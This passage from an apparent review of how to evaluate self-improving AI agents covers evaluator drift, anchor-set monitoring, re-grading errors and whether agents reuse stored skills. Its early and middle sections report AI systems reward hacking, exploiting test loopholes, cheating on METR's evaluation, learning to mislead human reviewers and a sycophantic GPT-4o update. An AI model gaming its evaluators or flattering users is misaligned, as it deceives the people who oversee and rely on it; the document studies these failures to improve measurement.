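The agent can also adapt within one session by reading the evaluator's feedback and trying again. Researchers call the resulting fault in-context reward hacking. In *Spontaneous Reward Hacking in Iterative Self-Refinement*, Pan, He and colleagues (2024) had a model revise 23 college application essays five times each, while a second copy of the model scored every version and suggested changes. Three people also rated each version without seeing the others. With GPT-3.5, the evaluator's scores rose and then levelled off, while the human ratings fell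 at the end. With GPT-4, the evaluator's scores were still inflated, but the human ratings rose in the later versions.

In a control condition, GPT-3.5 judged each essay without the preceding conversation, and its scores stayed close to the human ones. The inflation therefore came from judging the revised essays after a conversation shared with the author, which changed the judge's input while its weights and rubric stayed fixed. When the author and judge saw different amounts of that conversation, the gap between the judge's scores and the human ones was no longer statistically significant.

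Pan and colleagues also describe concurrent work by another group, in which a model rewrote tweets to increase engagement and the tweets became more toxic. Toxicity was a side effect that the evaluator didn't measure, whereas the essay judge inaccurately scored the quality it was meant to measure.

Later work studies agents and code rather than essays. *COBALT* (2026) gave models incorrect test results for their programs. The models couldn't alter the tests, but even recent models often changed their code to fit the tests. Such a test first rejects correct code, then passes the code after the agent has made it wrong.

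*Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026) let agents keep their memory across a series of ten word games that had a known loophole. Three models played 20 series each. They often needed several games to discover the loophole, but after using it once, they almost always used it again. Their win record was therefore a fair measure of skill in the early games but a poor one in later games. Two other models never used the loophole in this set-up.

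In *SpecBench*, Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues (2026) had coding agents build 30 programs, ranging from a file parser to an operating system. The agents could run visible tests of each feature and revise their code, while an outer program selected which version to develop further. Hidden tests then used the same features in combination. Nearly every agent passed almost all the visible tests, but Claude Code scored 43 to 48 percentage points lower on the hidden tests than on the visible ones with each of three search methods.

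That gap alone doesn't prove that the agents exploited the tests. Combining features is harder than building them separately, so a flawed program written without any exploit would also show a gap, and Zhao and colleagues found deliberate exploits to be rare. Better evidence of adaptation is that the typical gap grew in the later steps of the search for both Codex and Claude Code. Further work on the visible tests therefore made them a less accurate measure of whether the program worked.

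When an agent saves a revised prompt, the revision also affects later sessions. Wahi describes a production system in which a prompt edit adopted the judge's preferred vocabulary. The judge then passed 80.0% of the agent's explanations, up from 23.1%, but the agent was no more precise at identifying defects.

### Changing only the evaluator

These studies mostly compare an agent's score with a better measure of its work. Park and Choi, whose draft introduced the term "progress mirage", instead changed the evaluator and kept the agent, tools, task and budget the same. The agent edited a website to increase sign-ups. A simulator counted how many of a fixed group of artificial users would sign up, based on four features of the site: a clear call to action, page size, text length and the number of steps. The agent could not access the simulator.

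In each cycle the agent proposed a change, and the system kept it only if the evaluator accepted it. With self-grading, the system accepted any real edit for which the agent gave a reason. In the judge condition, a stronger model read the site's files, the proposed change and its own past verdicts. It was told to reject changes without good evidence. The external evaluator accepted a change only if simulated sign-ups rose. Each condition had three runs of six cycles, starting from an average of 33.3 sign-ups.

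| Evaluator | Accepted, of changes that did not help | Accepted, of changes that helped | Highest sign-ups | Final sign-ups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-grade | 100% | 100% | 95.0 | 76.7 |
| Stronger model as judge | 40% | 63% | 100.0 | 86.7 |
| External count | 0% | 100% | 113.0 | 113.0 |

The agent claimed an improvement in all 54 cycles, but 56% of its changes didn't increase sign-ups. The judge was more accurate than the agent's self-grade, yet four of the nine changes it accepted lowered sign-ups. It had access to the page's length but not to how the simulated users would respond to it.

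The external evaluator had a perfect record because it used the same count that the researchers used to score the result. The count was also flawed, since it rewarded the removal of an email verification step, a change the judge had rejected because it would let in unverified accounts.

Park and Choi acknowledge that the agent may have made better proposals because it had better information, since the external evaluator also told it how much sign-ups had changed and what the current total was. They ran three more trials in which the agent received only the verdict. Final sign-ups averaged 110.0, compared with 113.0 with full feedback, so the extra numbers seem to have made little difference. But individual runs ranged from 92 to 130, so a sizeable effect is still possible. The draft also contradicts itself on whether the fuller feedback reduced the number of harmful proposals.

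They also changed their main measure after registering it. The original counted an accepted change as an error only if sign-ups stayed exactly the same, and by that definition all three evaluators had an error rate of zero. The new measure also counts changes that lowered sign-ups, which is more sensible, but the result is best treated as exploratory.

In one self-graded run, the same evaluator was right early and wrong later. It accepted all six proposed changes, but the first three raised sign-ups from 33 to 104 and the next three lowered them to 91. Its false positive rate was 100% throughout, while the supply of good proposals changed. The experiment is therefore evidence about what information an evaluator needs, not a measurement of error rates rising as an agent adapts.

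### Human reviewers and users

Training can also make a model's mistakes harder for human reviewers to spot. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a model to produce answers that people are likely to approve. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024), people had 3 to 10 minutes to judge answers to questions about long texts and to programming problems. After RLHF, their false positive rate rose by 24.1% on the reading questions and 18.3% on the programming problems, although the model was no better at either task. People with more time might have caught more errors.

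A related problem later appeared in a deployed product. On 24 April 2025, OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, that made it sycophantic. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive actions, and OpenAI began withdrawing the update on 28 April. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Together with other changes, this weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

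OpenAI had tested the update before release on a small number of users, who seemed to like it. But those tests relied partly on the same kind of thumbs-up data that the training had rewarded, so they were unlikely to reveal the problem. Some expert testers had said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it because the user results were good. OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment, and the update had changed several things at once, including how the model used memory. The case therefore doesn't show how much of the sycophancy came from user ratings alone.

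### One model, three time horizons

When a model exploits a test, the reported result can depend more on how the evaluator handles those attempts than on the model's ability. METR (2026) found this in June when it evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. It was measuring the model's 50% time horizon, which is how long a skilled human takes to do tasks that the model completes in half of its attempts. METR detected more cheating than with any public model it had tested in the same set-up. It defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the evaluation or using strategies the task forbids.

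| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | Over 270 hours | not given |

Counting cheating attempts as successes treats every exploit as ability. METR's standard method counts them as failures, which may understate the model's ability, since the model might have solved some of those tasks honestly. Discarding the attempts left no data for several of the long tasks that matter most to the estimate. Even the lowest figure depends on METR having caught the cheating, because an undetected attempt would still count as a success.

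METR doesn't consider any of the three figures a robust measurement. It concluded from other benchmarks and the long-term trend that the model was not far beyond the state of the art. Some of those benchmark scores came from OpenAI, which also had to approve the post before publication, though METR says it didn't change its conclusions in response. METR also notes that prompts and task wording can affect how often a model cheats.

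### When a fixed evaluator holds up

An imperfect evaluator becomes less accurate as the agent adapts only if the agent can produce the answers that the evaluator overrates and those answers earn more reward than doing the task properly. In Egashira and colleagues' experiments, planted false positives that the model had almost no way to exploit only slowed learning, much as random errors do. Gupta and Joshi report that the model didn't exploit a planted error that was rewarded only half the time, because the advantage was too small.

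Whether an agent discovers an evaluator's errors also depends on chance. In another experiment that Gupta and Joshi review, five of ten training runs against a language-model judge collapsed, mostly after the model settled on exploiting the judge's errors within about 170 steps. A single successful run is therefore weak evidence that an evaluator is safe to train against.

Evaluators do better when they can directly check the requirements for success. Park and Choi repeated their experiment with five requirements that anyone could check by reading the website's files, such as having an email field and exactly three steps. The judge that had accepted 40% of unhelpful changes now accepted none. Self-grading still failed, because half of the changes it accepted added nothing.

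Keeping the agent's answers close to those on which the evaluator was tested also limits the damage. Wahi gives a bound for this. If the evaluator's error on any single answer lies within a range of width M, its average overestimate can change by at most

M × √(d ÷ 2)

where d is the KL divergence, a standard measure of how far the agent's answers have moved from the original ones. For pass-or-fail verdicts, M is at most 2, so a d of 0.02 limits the change to 20 percentage points. The bound is loose, however. Choosing the better of two answers can bring d to about 0.19, for which the bound is 62 points. In practice, *From Curiosity to Caution* found that a more cautious selection rule kept improving as the number of candidates grew, where ordinary best-of-n selection declined.

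Better evaluators can also help, but they don't always. When Zhao and colleagues added visible tests that combined features, the gap between scores on visible and hidden tests fell from 35 to 9 points for a database program but grew by 25 points for a compiler. *Gaia2* (2026) reports that an agent learned to exploit the first version of a benchmark's evaluator and that adding one check stopped it, but the evaluator was then no longer fixed.

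When Mahmoud and colleagues used a stronger evaluator, the share of new credits that were wrong showed no upward trend, staying between 15% and 21% in medicine and between 19% and 28% in science. But that evaluator could apply only the criteria on its list. When strong judges compared answers without the list, they preferred the original model's answers to the trained model's, which were more complete but less accurate, less concise and less relevant.

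## When a score moves, has the system changed or the evaluator?

People also replace and rewrite evaluators. The refund shop's provider might update the model that reviews the agent's decisions. The shop might also reword the reviewer's instructions or bring in new staff to check tickets. Any of these changes can create a false rise in the score or hide a real one.

Some of these changes depend on the agent, while others only happen at about the same time.

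| What changes | When it only coincides with the agent's changes | When it depends on the agent |
|---|---|---|
| Judge model | The provider updates it for all customers | Developers retrain it on the agent's outputs |
| Tests | New ones arrive on a fixed schedule | Someone writes new ones to target what the agent passes or fails |
| Scoring code | Developers fix an unrelated bug | Developers close a loophole the agent exploited |
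| Human reviewers | Someone joins or leaves | Reviewers adjust their standards to the outputs they have seen |

If the evaluator happens to change at the same time as the agent, its change can raise or lower the score. Waiting may be enough to tell the two effects apart, since the next updates to the agent and the evaluator probably won't fall in the same week. Waiting won't help if the evaluator changes because the agent did, since the two then always change together. A provider update can also change both at once if the agent and its judge run on the same model.

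### Scoring both systems with both evaluators

The most direct way to separate a change in the system from a change in the evaluator is to score the old and new systems with both the old and new evaluators. Suppose the shop does this and gets the following scores.

| | Old evaluator | New evaluator |
|---|---|---|
| Old system | 70 | 75 |
| New system | 72 | 76 |

The shop's chart shows a rise of 6 points, from 70 to 76. But the new system scores only 2 points higher than the old one with the old evaluator, and 1 point higher with the new one. The other 4 or 5 points come from the change of evaluator.

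The difference between the two gains, 1 − 2 = −1, is called the interaction. A nonzero interaction means that the new system's measured improvement depends on which evaluator is used. If the interaction were zero, the new evaluator would have raised both systems' scores by the same amount.

Ordinary label errors can produce an interaction even when neither evaluator favours either system. Suppose the true success rates are 75% and 77.5%. An evaluator with false positive and false negative rates of 10% records 70% and 72%. One with a false positive rate of 45% and a false negative rate of 15% records 75% and 76%. These are the scores in the table, but the true gain is 2.5 points, more than either evaluator recorded. The crossed design splits a change in recorded scores into parts, but finding the true gain still takes trusted labels.

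A large positive interaction would be more worrying. If the new system scored 82 with the new evaluator, the gain would be 2 points with the old evaluator and 7 with the new one. The new evaluator might favour the new system's habits, or it might detect real improvements that the old one missed. The shop could find out by having people check the outputs on which the evaluators gave different verdicts.

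A small interaction may be due to chance, because with 500 tickets per system, each score has a standard error of about 2 points. Both evaluators should score the same outputs, so that differences between tickets aren't mistaken for differences between evaluators.

*Evolutionary Safety of Recursive Self-Improving AI* recommends the same two comparisons for self-improving systems: scoring successive system versions with one reference evaluator, and rescoring the same outputs with different evaluator versions. It adds that a failure exposed by a new test may have existed in earlier versions of the system, so the latest update didn't necessarily cause it.

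The shop may not be able to fill in the whole table, because providers withdraw old judges. But it can still have the new judge score saved outputs from the old system. If they get a 75, then 5 of the 6 points came from the change of judge.

### Re-grading saved attempts

Rescoring old work can introduce new errors. The benchmark τ²-bench, in which an agent serves simulated customers, has a command that re-grades saved attempts with newer scoring code. In *Silent Instrument Errors Reorder Agent Leaderboards*, Liu (2026) applied four versions of the scoring code to public result files.

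Four files of telecom results lost between 59 and 82 points when a command rescored them, with one falling from 99% to 17%, although the agents' recorded actions had not changed. The files came from a "solo" mode, which the command detects by checking for one particular agent name, but they carried the name of a closely related agent. The command therefore rebuilt the test environment without the customer's tools, and every recorded call to those tools failed. It printed a warning for each failed call but still reported a score. A similar file with the expected name kept its original score, which suggests that the name check caused the drops.

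Correct changes to the scoring code also alter results. After an announced fix to the banking tasks, no pass became a failure, but Gemini 3 Flash rose from ninth place to a tie for fifth. Liu varied the scoring code and the task data separately and traced all of the change to the code. A release also changed the success criteria for 14 of the 50 airline tasks. Re-grading four older files changed 77 of 800 results, some from pass to fail and others from fail to pass, and reversed the order of two models.

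Scoring code can also treat two agents differently without anyone editing it. On the database tasks in an airline benchmark, the Holistic Agent Leaderboard (HAL) scored a general-purpose agent 13 points below an agent built for the benchmark. The grader ran only when a conversation formally ended. The general agent often sent a closing message and stopped, and the simulated customer usually didn't reply with the signal that would end the conversation. As a result, the grader ran on 51% of the general agent's attempts and 98% of the other agent's, and HAL recorded the ungraded attempts as failures.

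Grading the missing attempts raised the general agent's score from 30% to 43% and closed the gap. Most of the gain came from tasks where leaving the database untouched counts as correct, so an agent could pass some of them by doing nothing. On tasks that required a change to the database, its score still rose from 28% to 33%. A learning loop that changed only how an agent ends its conversations could therefore move the recorded success rate by several points.

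HAL's saved records had another fault. In 68% of 2,334 airline records, the list of the agent's actions also contained the grader's reference solution. In 58 of them, the agent had called no tools, yet the record showed the full correct sequence. A loop that wrote lessons from these records would credit the agent with actions it never took.

HAL's maintainers reproduced these faults on their own archive within five weeks and added notices to the leaderboard. Liu recommends publishing the share of attempts that the grader scored, naming the evaluator version beside each result, and stopping re-grading when too many replayed actions return different results from the original. The audit covered only two leaderboards, so it doesn't show how common such errors are elsewhere.

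### A judge that may have changed without notice

Changes to a judge model are harder to trace, because the provider controls the model. *A Diagnostic Framework and Multi-Evaluator Audit of Evaluator-Driven Preference Dynamics* (Liu, 2026) reports that results with GPT-4o as the judge reversed within about a month.

In the experiment, an agent chose among 11 prompting strategies. In each round, GPT-4o compared an answer written with the chosen strategy to one written with a fixed baseline strategy, and the agent became more likely to reuse strategies that won. A coefficient measured how far the habits learned on one kind of task carried over to another, with zero meaning not at all. Over eight runs in May 2026, the coefficient averaged 1.18, and its lowest value was 0.74. Over eight runs in June, with the same settings and the same model name, it was exactly zero every time.

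Liu attributes the reversal to a silent update of GPT-4o, but other explanations are at least as plausible. The requests went through a third-party gateway, and *EPC* (2026), a companion protocol, lists gateway behaviour as a known source of error. On 27 June, five runs through another gateway averaged 1.25, close to the May result. *EPC* also acknowledges that nobody had repeated the GPT-4o measurements directly through OpenAI.

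Eight exact zeros are also suspicious because the agent picks its strategies partly at random. They could occur if the agent never learned anything. In *EPC*, the agent skips an update when the program can't read the judge's reply as a verdict, so a gateway that returned unusable replies would produce zeros. In a separate check, Liu found perfectly even strategy weights and zero accuracy in GPT-4o data and discarded the data as an artifact, which would fit this explanation.

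The study therefore doesn't establish that the model changed, but it shows that a conclusion can reverse while the researcher's settings and the judge's recorded name stay the same. Recording the model name isn't enough to detect a change in the evaluator.

### New reviewers and shifting standards

A change in who does the reviewing can disrupt scores as much as a change in the version of an automated evaluator. Zhang and Esposito (2026), in *Reliability of AI Agents*, studied an AI agent that conducts video job interviews for the recruiting firm micro1. Between March and August 2026, reviewers scored 2,611 recordings in 14 batches. The raw average score rose by only 0.002 standard deviations a month.

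One reviewer scored recordings in every batch and worked alone until 21 May, when a second, stricter reviewer joined. Within the same batches, the second reviewer's scores averaged 0.79 standard deviations lower. On 10 August, the second reviewer scored 112 of the 260 recordings, or 43%, which lowered the average by 0.43 × 0.79 = 0.34 standard deviations. This hid most of the agent's estimated improvement of 0.48 since 9 May. After adjusting for who did the scoring, Zhang and Esposito estimate that the agent improved by 0.102 standard deviations a month. The estimate from the first reviewer's scores alone is 0.124.

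A single correction for each reviewer would not have been enough, because the newcomer scored 1.40 standard deviations lower on response delays but only 0.13 lower on the structure of the conversation. The newcomer flagged critical failures in 2.0% of recordings, compared with 5.0% for the other reviewer. The two reviewers also scored different recordings, so the adjustment assumes that their interviews were equally difficult.

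The adjustment can't detect a change in standards that both reviewers share, or a change in the people being interviewed. But support tickets about interviews fell by about 10% a month relative to those about technical problems, which supports the conclusion that the agent improved, though not the estimated size of the improvement.

The agent's ratings also moved between its logged updates. Zhang and Esposito estimate that after about five weeks, this unexplained movement creates as much uncertainty as the largest difference they observed around an update. The estimate is imprecise because it depends heavily on a few abrupt jumps. The absence of a logged update is weak evidence that the system stayed the same, since a provider can change a model without changing its name.

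Reviewers' standards can also shift when the same people do all the scoring. Zhang, Wang and Chen (2025), in *Scientific judgment drifts over time in AI ideation*, asked 63 researchers to rate research ideas twice, typically about three weeks apart. In each round, a researcher rated six AI-generated ideas and one idea from a published paper. The published idea was the same in both rounds. Between rounds, the team tuned its idea-selection system to match the first set of ratings.

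On a scale from 0 to 10, people rated the AI ideas 0.29 points higher the second time, but they also rated the unchanged idea 0.44 points higher. When Zhang and colleagues subtracted each person's change on the unchanged idea, the AI ideas' gain, which might have looked like a successful update, became a loss of 0.16 points.

The evidence for drifting standards is weaker than the paper's title suggests. The repeated idea's score rose, but the rise wasn't statistically significant (P = 0.12). The 95% interval for the corrected result runs from a loss of 0.77 to a gain of 0.45, which includes the original gain. The study therefore shows that the raw gain is poor evidence that the update worked, but it doesn't show that the update failed.

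One repeated idea per person was too few for a precise correction. People's ratings of the same idea varied so much that an individual's score would have to change by about 4.4 points to stand out from ordinary variation. The update could also make only a limited difference, because nearly half of the AI ideas appeared on both occasions. Excluding those ideas gave a raw gain of 0.57 points and a corrected gain of 0.12, again with no significant effect.

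### Tests that evolve with the agents

Developers sometimes change the evaluator on purpose, because a fixed test stops distinguishing between agents once they pass nearly all of its tasks. A task that two agents both pass provides no evidence about which is better. If an agent already passes 89% of the tasks, it can improve its score only on the other 11%.

*Self-Evolving Evaluation Environments for Computer-Use Agents* (Wang, Tong and colleagues, 2026) describes CUA-SEE, a system that keeps writing new tasks for agents that operate desktop software, starting from the OSWorld benchmark. In each round, several agents attempt the current tasks. CUA-SEE sets aside attempts that failed for technical reasons and uses the rest to sort the tasks, for instance into those that every agent finds easy and those on which the agents' results differ. It then writes versions that are harder or cover more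 of the software's features.

Each new task also needs a new way to check the result. CUA-SEE keeps, modifies or removes each of the old task's checks and adds any new ones needed. One agent writes the checks while another separately produces a correct result, and each reviews the other's work. The finished checks agreed with human judgements 84.0% of the time.

The table shows the average scores of four agents.

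| Agent | Original tasks | Round 1 | Round 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi-K2.6 | 89.0 | 64.8 | 53.6 |
| Gemini-3.5-Flash | 80.0 | 61.2 | 49.3 |
| Seed-2.1-Pro | 78.0 | 61.7 | 44.6 |
| Qwen-3.7-Plus | 73.0 | 59.5 | 46.1 |

Each agent's score fell by at least 26 points because the tasks and scoring changed, not because the agents got worse. The new checks give partial credit, so the scores understate how much harder the tasks became. Kimi-K2.6 fully completed 89% of the original tasks but 19% of the tasks in round 4.

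The harder tasks left more room for future agents to improve, but they didn't separate these four more clearly. The gap between the best and worst was 16 points on the original tasks and 9 in round 4. A task that nearly every agent fails is no more useful for comparing agents than one that nearly every agent passes.

CUA-SEE makes scores comparable within a round by giving all the agents the same tasks. Each new task also keeps the central demand of the one it came from, which Wang and colleagues call a lineage anchor. The anchor keeps the subject matter comparable across rounds, but not the difficulty. An agent that scores 60 in round 4 is probably much better than one that scored 60 in round 1. Measuring progress between rounds still requires running the old agent on the new tasks, as in the crossed design.

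The system can also write tasks to find one agent's limits, usually making them harder after a success and easier after a failure. The test then depends heavily on the agent. A strong agent and a weak one could both pass about half of their tasks because the strong one gets harder tasks, so the difficulty an agent reaches would be more informative than its pass rate.

Scores are harder to compare over time when a judge learns from the agent's accepted work. Suppose the refund shop retrains its reviewer on decisions the reviewer has already approved, and some of them cite a real policy that doesn't apply to the case. The retrained reviewer may learn to treat such citations as a sign of a good decision. *Evolutionary Safety of Recursive Self-Improving AI* warns that revising an evaluator in this way can reinforce its blind spots.

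In the crossed design, this could produce a positive interaction, because the new agent would gain more with the retrained reviewer than with the old one. But the old reviewer had a milder form of the same weakness, so keeping it as the reference wouldn't solve the problem. The shop would need labels that came from neither reviewer.

### How frozen anchors identify a changed judge

An anchor set is a fixed set of cases with trusted labels, which the current evaluator rescores over time. *Who Drifted* (Li, 2026) uses one to decide whether a falling score comes from the system or from its evaluator. The method needs only the old evaluator's original scores on the anchors, not access to the old evaluator itself.

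A cheap judge scores every output, and a stronger, more expensive one scores a random sample. The sample corrects the cheap judge's average error. If the cheap judge averages 0.80 and the strong judge scores the sampled outputs 0.10 lower on average, the estimate is 0.70. Li applies this idea separately to each topic and each quality being rated, such as helpfulness. A combined monitor never detected a mild decline limited to one topic.

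The main monitor raises an alarm if the estimated quality falls too far below its starting level. A stricter judge would also lower the estimate, so the alarm doesn't identify the cause.

To tell whether the system or the judge has changed, Li sets aside 200 human-rated outputs as anchors before monitoring begins. After every fifth new output, the current strong judge rescores a randomly chosen anchor. The anchors and their human ratings stay fixed, so the system cannot affect this comparison. If the average gap between the judge's scores and the human ratings shifts, the judge has changed.

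A sequential test decides when the shift is large enough. Suppose the original judge scored the anchors 0.10 above the human ratings on average. Li converts the gap to a scale from 0 to 1 by adding 1 and halving the result, which gives 0.55. A stricter judge that scores everything 0.10 lower brings the gap down to 0.50. The test keeps a running total, starting at 1, and after each rescoring multiplies it by

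1 + λ × (0.55 − the latest gap)

where λ is the size of a "bet" that the judge has become stricter, chosen from the earlier results. With λ = 2, a gap of 0.50 multiplies the total by 1.1. If every rescoring gave this gap, the total would pass 100 after 49 of them, or 245 new outputs. Real gaps vary, so detection can take longer.

If the judge hasn't changed, the expected multiplier is 1, and the chance that the total ever reaches 100 is at most 1%. With five qualities, each tested for both stricter and more lenient scoring, the chance of any false alarm is at most 10%, however often someone checks. In simulated streams where nothing had changed, an ordinary 5% significance test, repeated after each rescoring, gave false alarms in 75% of streams, compared with 3% for the anchor test.

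The final step compares the timing of the two alarms. If the anchor alarm comes first, or within a set number of outputs after the main alarm, the method attributes the change to the judge. If only the main alarm sounds, or the anchor alarm comes too late, it attributes the change to the system. The method waits because a stricter judge may trigger the main alarm before enough anchors have been rescored.

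### How well the method works

Li tested the method on simulated streams of 1,200 outputs, built from a public dataset of chatbot answers and another of summaries, both with human ratings. Each change began after the first 300 outputs. To make the judge more lenient, Li replaced Gemini 3.1 Pro with Gemini 3.5 Flash, which raised most average scores by 0.02 to 0.07 on a scale from 0 to 1. To make it stricter, Li gave the original model harsher instructions, which lowered the average by as much as 0.15 for answers and 0.23 for summaries.

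The table shows how many runs gave the intended verdict, with a waiting period of 300 outputs.

| Change | Intended verdict | Chatbot answers | Summaries |
|---|---|---|---|
| More lenient judge | Judge | 60 of 60 | 50 of 60 |
| Stricter judge, with or without a worse system | Judge | 110 of 120 | 120 of 120 |
| Worse system only | System | 41 of 60 | 56 of 60 |
| No change | None | 58 of 60 | 58 of 60 |

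The paper's abstract gives 240 out of 240 for the stricter judge on summaries, but its results table covers only 120 runs.

The lenient judge was an easier test than it appears from the results, because the main monitor detects only falling scores. A judge that raised scores could hardly lead the method to attribute the change to the system. The stricter judge is therefore the better test. With a waiting period of 50 outputs, the method wrongly attributed the change to the system in 29 of 120 runs on chatbot answers. Extending the period to 300 outputs reduced this to 10 runs.

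Detection also depends on having enough anchors and rescoring them often enough. With 50 anchors and one rescoring for every 20 outputs, the method detected the lenient judge in only 4 of 60 runs on each dataset. In a test on chatbot answers with artificially lowered scores, this smaller set-up attributed 48 of 60 changes to the system, although all 60 came entirely from the judge, because the main alarm went off well before the anchor alarm.

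Even the full set-up was slow. In half of the cases where it detected the lenient judge, it needed more than about 500 outputs to do so. The set-up cost roughly 64% to 73% as much as having the strong judge score everything, depending on the waiting period and the data.

Li introduced all of these changes deliberately, so the experiments don't show how often the method would catch an unexpected change in live use. A "judge" verdict also doesn't rule out a decline in the system. When the system and the judge both get worse, the method returns "judge" by design, because the main monitor's scores are no longer reliable. The team then has to recalibrate the judge and test the system again.

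Developers of a learning loop usually want to know whether a *rise* in score is real. The anchors can reveal that a judge has become more lenient, but the main monitor isn't designed to confirm an improvement. The anchors are also pooled into a single test for each quality and direction, which could miss a change in the judge that affects only one topic.

### Anchors that age or leak

Anchors detect a change in the judge, but a judge can become less accurate without changing. The refund shop's reviewer stayed the same, so it would have scored old anchors as before, even as the agent's persuasive but wrong decisions made it less accurate. To detect that loss, the shop would also need people to label some of the agent's recent decisions.

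The labels can also become outdated. Suppose the shop extends its return period from 30 to 45 days and updates the judge's instructions. The judge now correctly approves a refund after 40 days, but the old human label still counts it as an error. The policy change then sets off the anchor alarm even though the judge hasn't got worse. Li acknowledges this problem and suggests relabelling the anchors periodically.

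Another risk, which Li doesn't test, is that the anchors leak into the judge's training data. A judge trained on them may reproduce their human ratings while scoring new outputs differently, so the alarm wouldn't go off. Leaks are especially likely with public datasets like the ones in these experiments, because a model's developer may have included them in its training data. Keeping the anchors private and out of the judge's training data reduces the risk.

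When the shop replaces old anchors, its results may change because the new set is easier or harder to judge, even if the judge hasn't changed. To separate the two, the shop can have the same judge score both sets before it retires the old one. If the gap from human ratings is 0.10 on the old set and 0.04 on the new one, the difference of 0.06 comes from the sets, and 0.04 becomes the new baseline. But if the old set's baseline was 0.02, the judge has already shifted by 0.08, and every later comparison with 0.04 would leave out that shift.

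## How often are stored skills and lessons used at all?

Even correct labels don't help if the agent never uses what the loop stored. The refund shop's holiday rule can affect a refund only if the system offers it to the agent, either in a list or in search results, and the agent then invokes it.

Suppose the search finds the rule for 80% of holiday returns, and the agent opens it in 60% of those cases. The agent then reads the rule for 48% of holiday returns. For the other 52%, it works as if the rule had never been stored. Even when the agent reads the rule, it may not act any differently.

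Usage figures also depend on what researchers count. If an agent opens the same skill on every ticket and ignores 99 others, it uses a skill on 100% of its tickets but uses only 1% of its library.

### Early libraries of lemmas and tools

Doubts about whether stored skills are reused predate today's skill files. LEGO-Prover, which writes mathematical proofs, stores lemmas, small proven statements that later proofs can cite. TroVE stores Python functions for later maths problems. LEGO-Prover and TroVE both reported higher accuracy than the same kind of model achieved without a library.

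Berlot-Attwell, Rudzicz and Si (2024) found in *Library Learning Doesn't* that reuse of stored items was extremely rare in the two systems. Their follow-up, *LLM Library Learning Fails* (2025), found no evidence that LEGO-Prover directly reused its learned lemmas.

The gains therefore needed another explanation, and extra computation was an obvious candidate. Building a library takes additional model calls, which a model without a library could use for more attempts. If a model has a 30% chance of proving a theorem on each independent attempt, two attempts give it a 51% chance. The 2025 follow-up found that LEGO-Prover's advantage disappeared once the comparison accounted for the amount of computation. *A Compute-Matched Re-Evaluation of TroVE on MATH* (2025) similarly found that TroVE's advantage shrank to about one percentage point.

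These studies covered only two systems and only mathematical problems. Agents now store skills in a different form and have more explicit ways to load them.

### How an agent decides whether to load a skill

A skill is usually a folder containing a file called SKILL.md, which holds a name, a short description and instructions. The folder may also contain scripts and reference material. Anthropic released this format in December 2025, and several coding agents now support it, including Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex.

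The agent loads a skill in stages. At the start of a task, it sees only the names and descriptions of the available skills. If one seems to fit the task, the agent makes a tool call to load the full instructions. It can then open the other files in the folder as it needs them.

Staged loading saves space in the model's input. *Demystifying Agent Skills for Smart Contract Auditing* (Gao, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) collected 83 skills whose main files average 1,810 tokens (the word fragments that models process), so loading them all would take about 150,000 tokens. By comparison, *Learning by Doing* (Chalef, Evans and colleagues, 2026) listed the names and descriptions of 62 skills in about 2,300 tokens.

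The drawback is that the agent has to judge a skill's relevance before reading most of it. If the shop names its holiday rule "Policy notes 7" and gives it a vague description, the agent has little reason to open it. Improving the skill's instructions won't help, because the agent doesn't see them until it opens the skill.

*Skill Roulette* (Lee, Lulla and colleagues, 2026) collects evidence that skills' names and descriptions are often inadequate. In one sample of skills from public code repositories, 26.4% had no description that an agent could use to choose them. In a separate test of 600 skills, 64 had descriptions that failed to trigger loading. On a benchmark of 80,000 skills, hiding the skills' instructions from search systems lowered their selection accuracy by 37 to 44 percentage points.

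Failing to load a skill matters more when a task needs several skills. In an example from Lee and colleagues, an agent makes four independent decisions, each with a 60% chance of loading the right skill, so it loads all four only about 13% of the time (0.6⁴). It may do better if it can recover from a missed skill later in the task.

### Smart-contract audits

Loading rates varied most in Gao and colleagues' study of smart contracts, which are programs that hold and transfer money on a blockchain. They tested seven combinations of agent software and model on the same 40 audits, which contained 120 known vulnerabilities. Each combination did the audits once with 83 skills available and once without them. The researchers never told the agents to use skills, and they counted a skill as used only if the agent read its full instructions.

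| Agent software and model | Audits in which the agent read a skill | Different skills read | Vulnerabilities found without skills | Vulnerabilities found with skills |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Codex, GPT-5.5 | 40 of 40 | 27 | 79 | 97 |
| Antigravity, Gemini 3.5 Flash | 13 of 40 | 2 | 47 | 50 |
| OpenCode, GLM-5.1 | 3 of 40 | 6 | 36 | 41 |
| OpenCode, DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 1 of 40 | 2 | 34 | 31 |
| Claude Code, Opus 4.8 | 0 of 40 | 0 | 62 | 64 |
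| Codex, DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 0 of 40 | 0 | 34 | 32 |
| Claude Code, DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 0 of 40 | 0 | 32 | 29 |

Codex with GPT-5.5 was the only combination with a large gain. It read about three skills per audit, often loading a new one when it reached a different kind of code, but it never opened 56 of the 83 skills.

The three combinations that never read a skill found between three fewer and two more vulnerabilities when skills were available. The skills' instructions can't have caused this, so the changes give a rough idea of how much results vary for other reasons. GLM-5.1's gain of five is only slightly larger, and the agent read skills in just three audits, so most of that gain probably had another cause.

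Skills that an agent never reads may still affect it, because it sees their names and descriptions. In two of the three combinations where the agent never read a skill, Gao and colleagues found a statistically significant change in its reasoning or actions when skills were available. They tested two measures for each combination, which raises the chance of a false positive. Lee and colleagues plan to test more directly whether just making a skill available leads an agent to run tests or update documentation when nobody asked it to.

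### Agents that almost always read a skill

Chalef and colleagues report much higher rates for recent models. They work for Zep AI, which sells the skill service they tested. A strong model, Claude Opus 5.5, first attempted a set of tasks, and the service wrote skills from the model's verified successes. Three cheaper models, GPT-6 Luna, Claude Haiku 5.5 and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, then attempted the same tasks with and without the skills.

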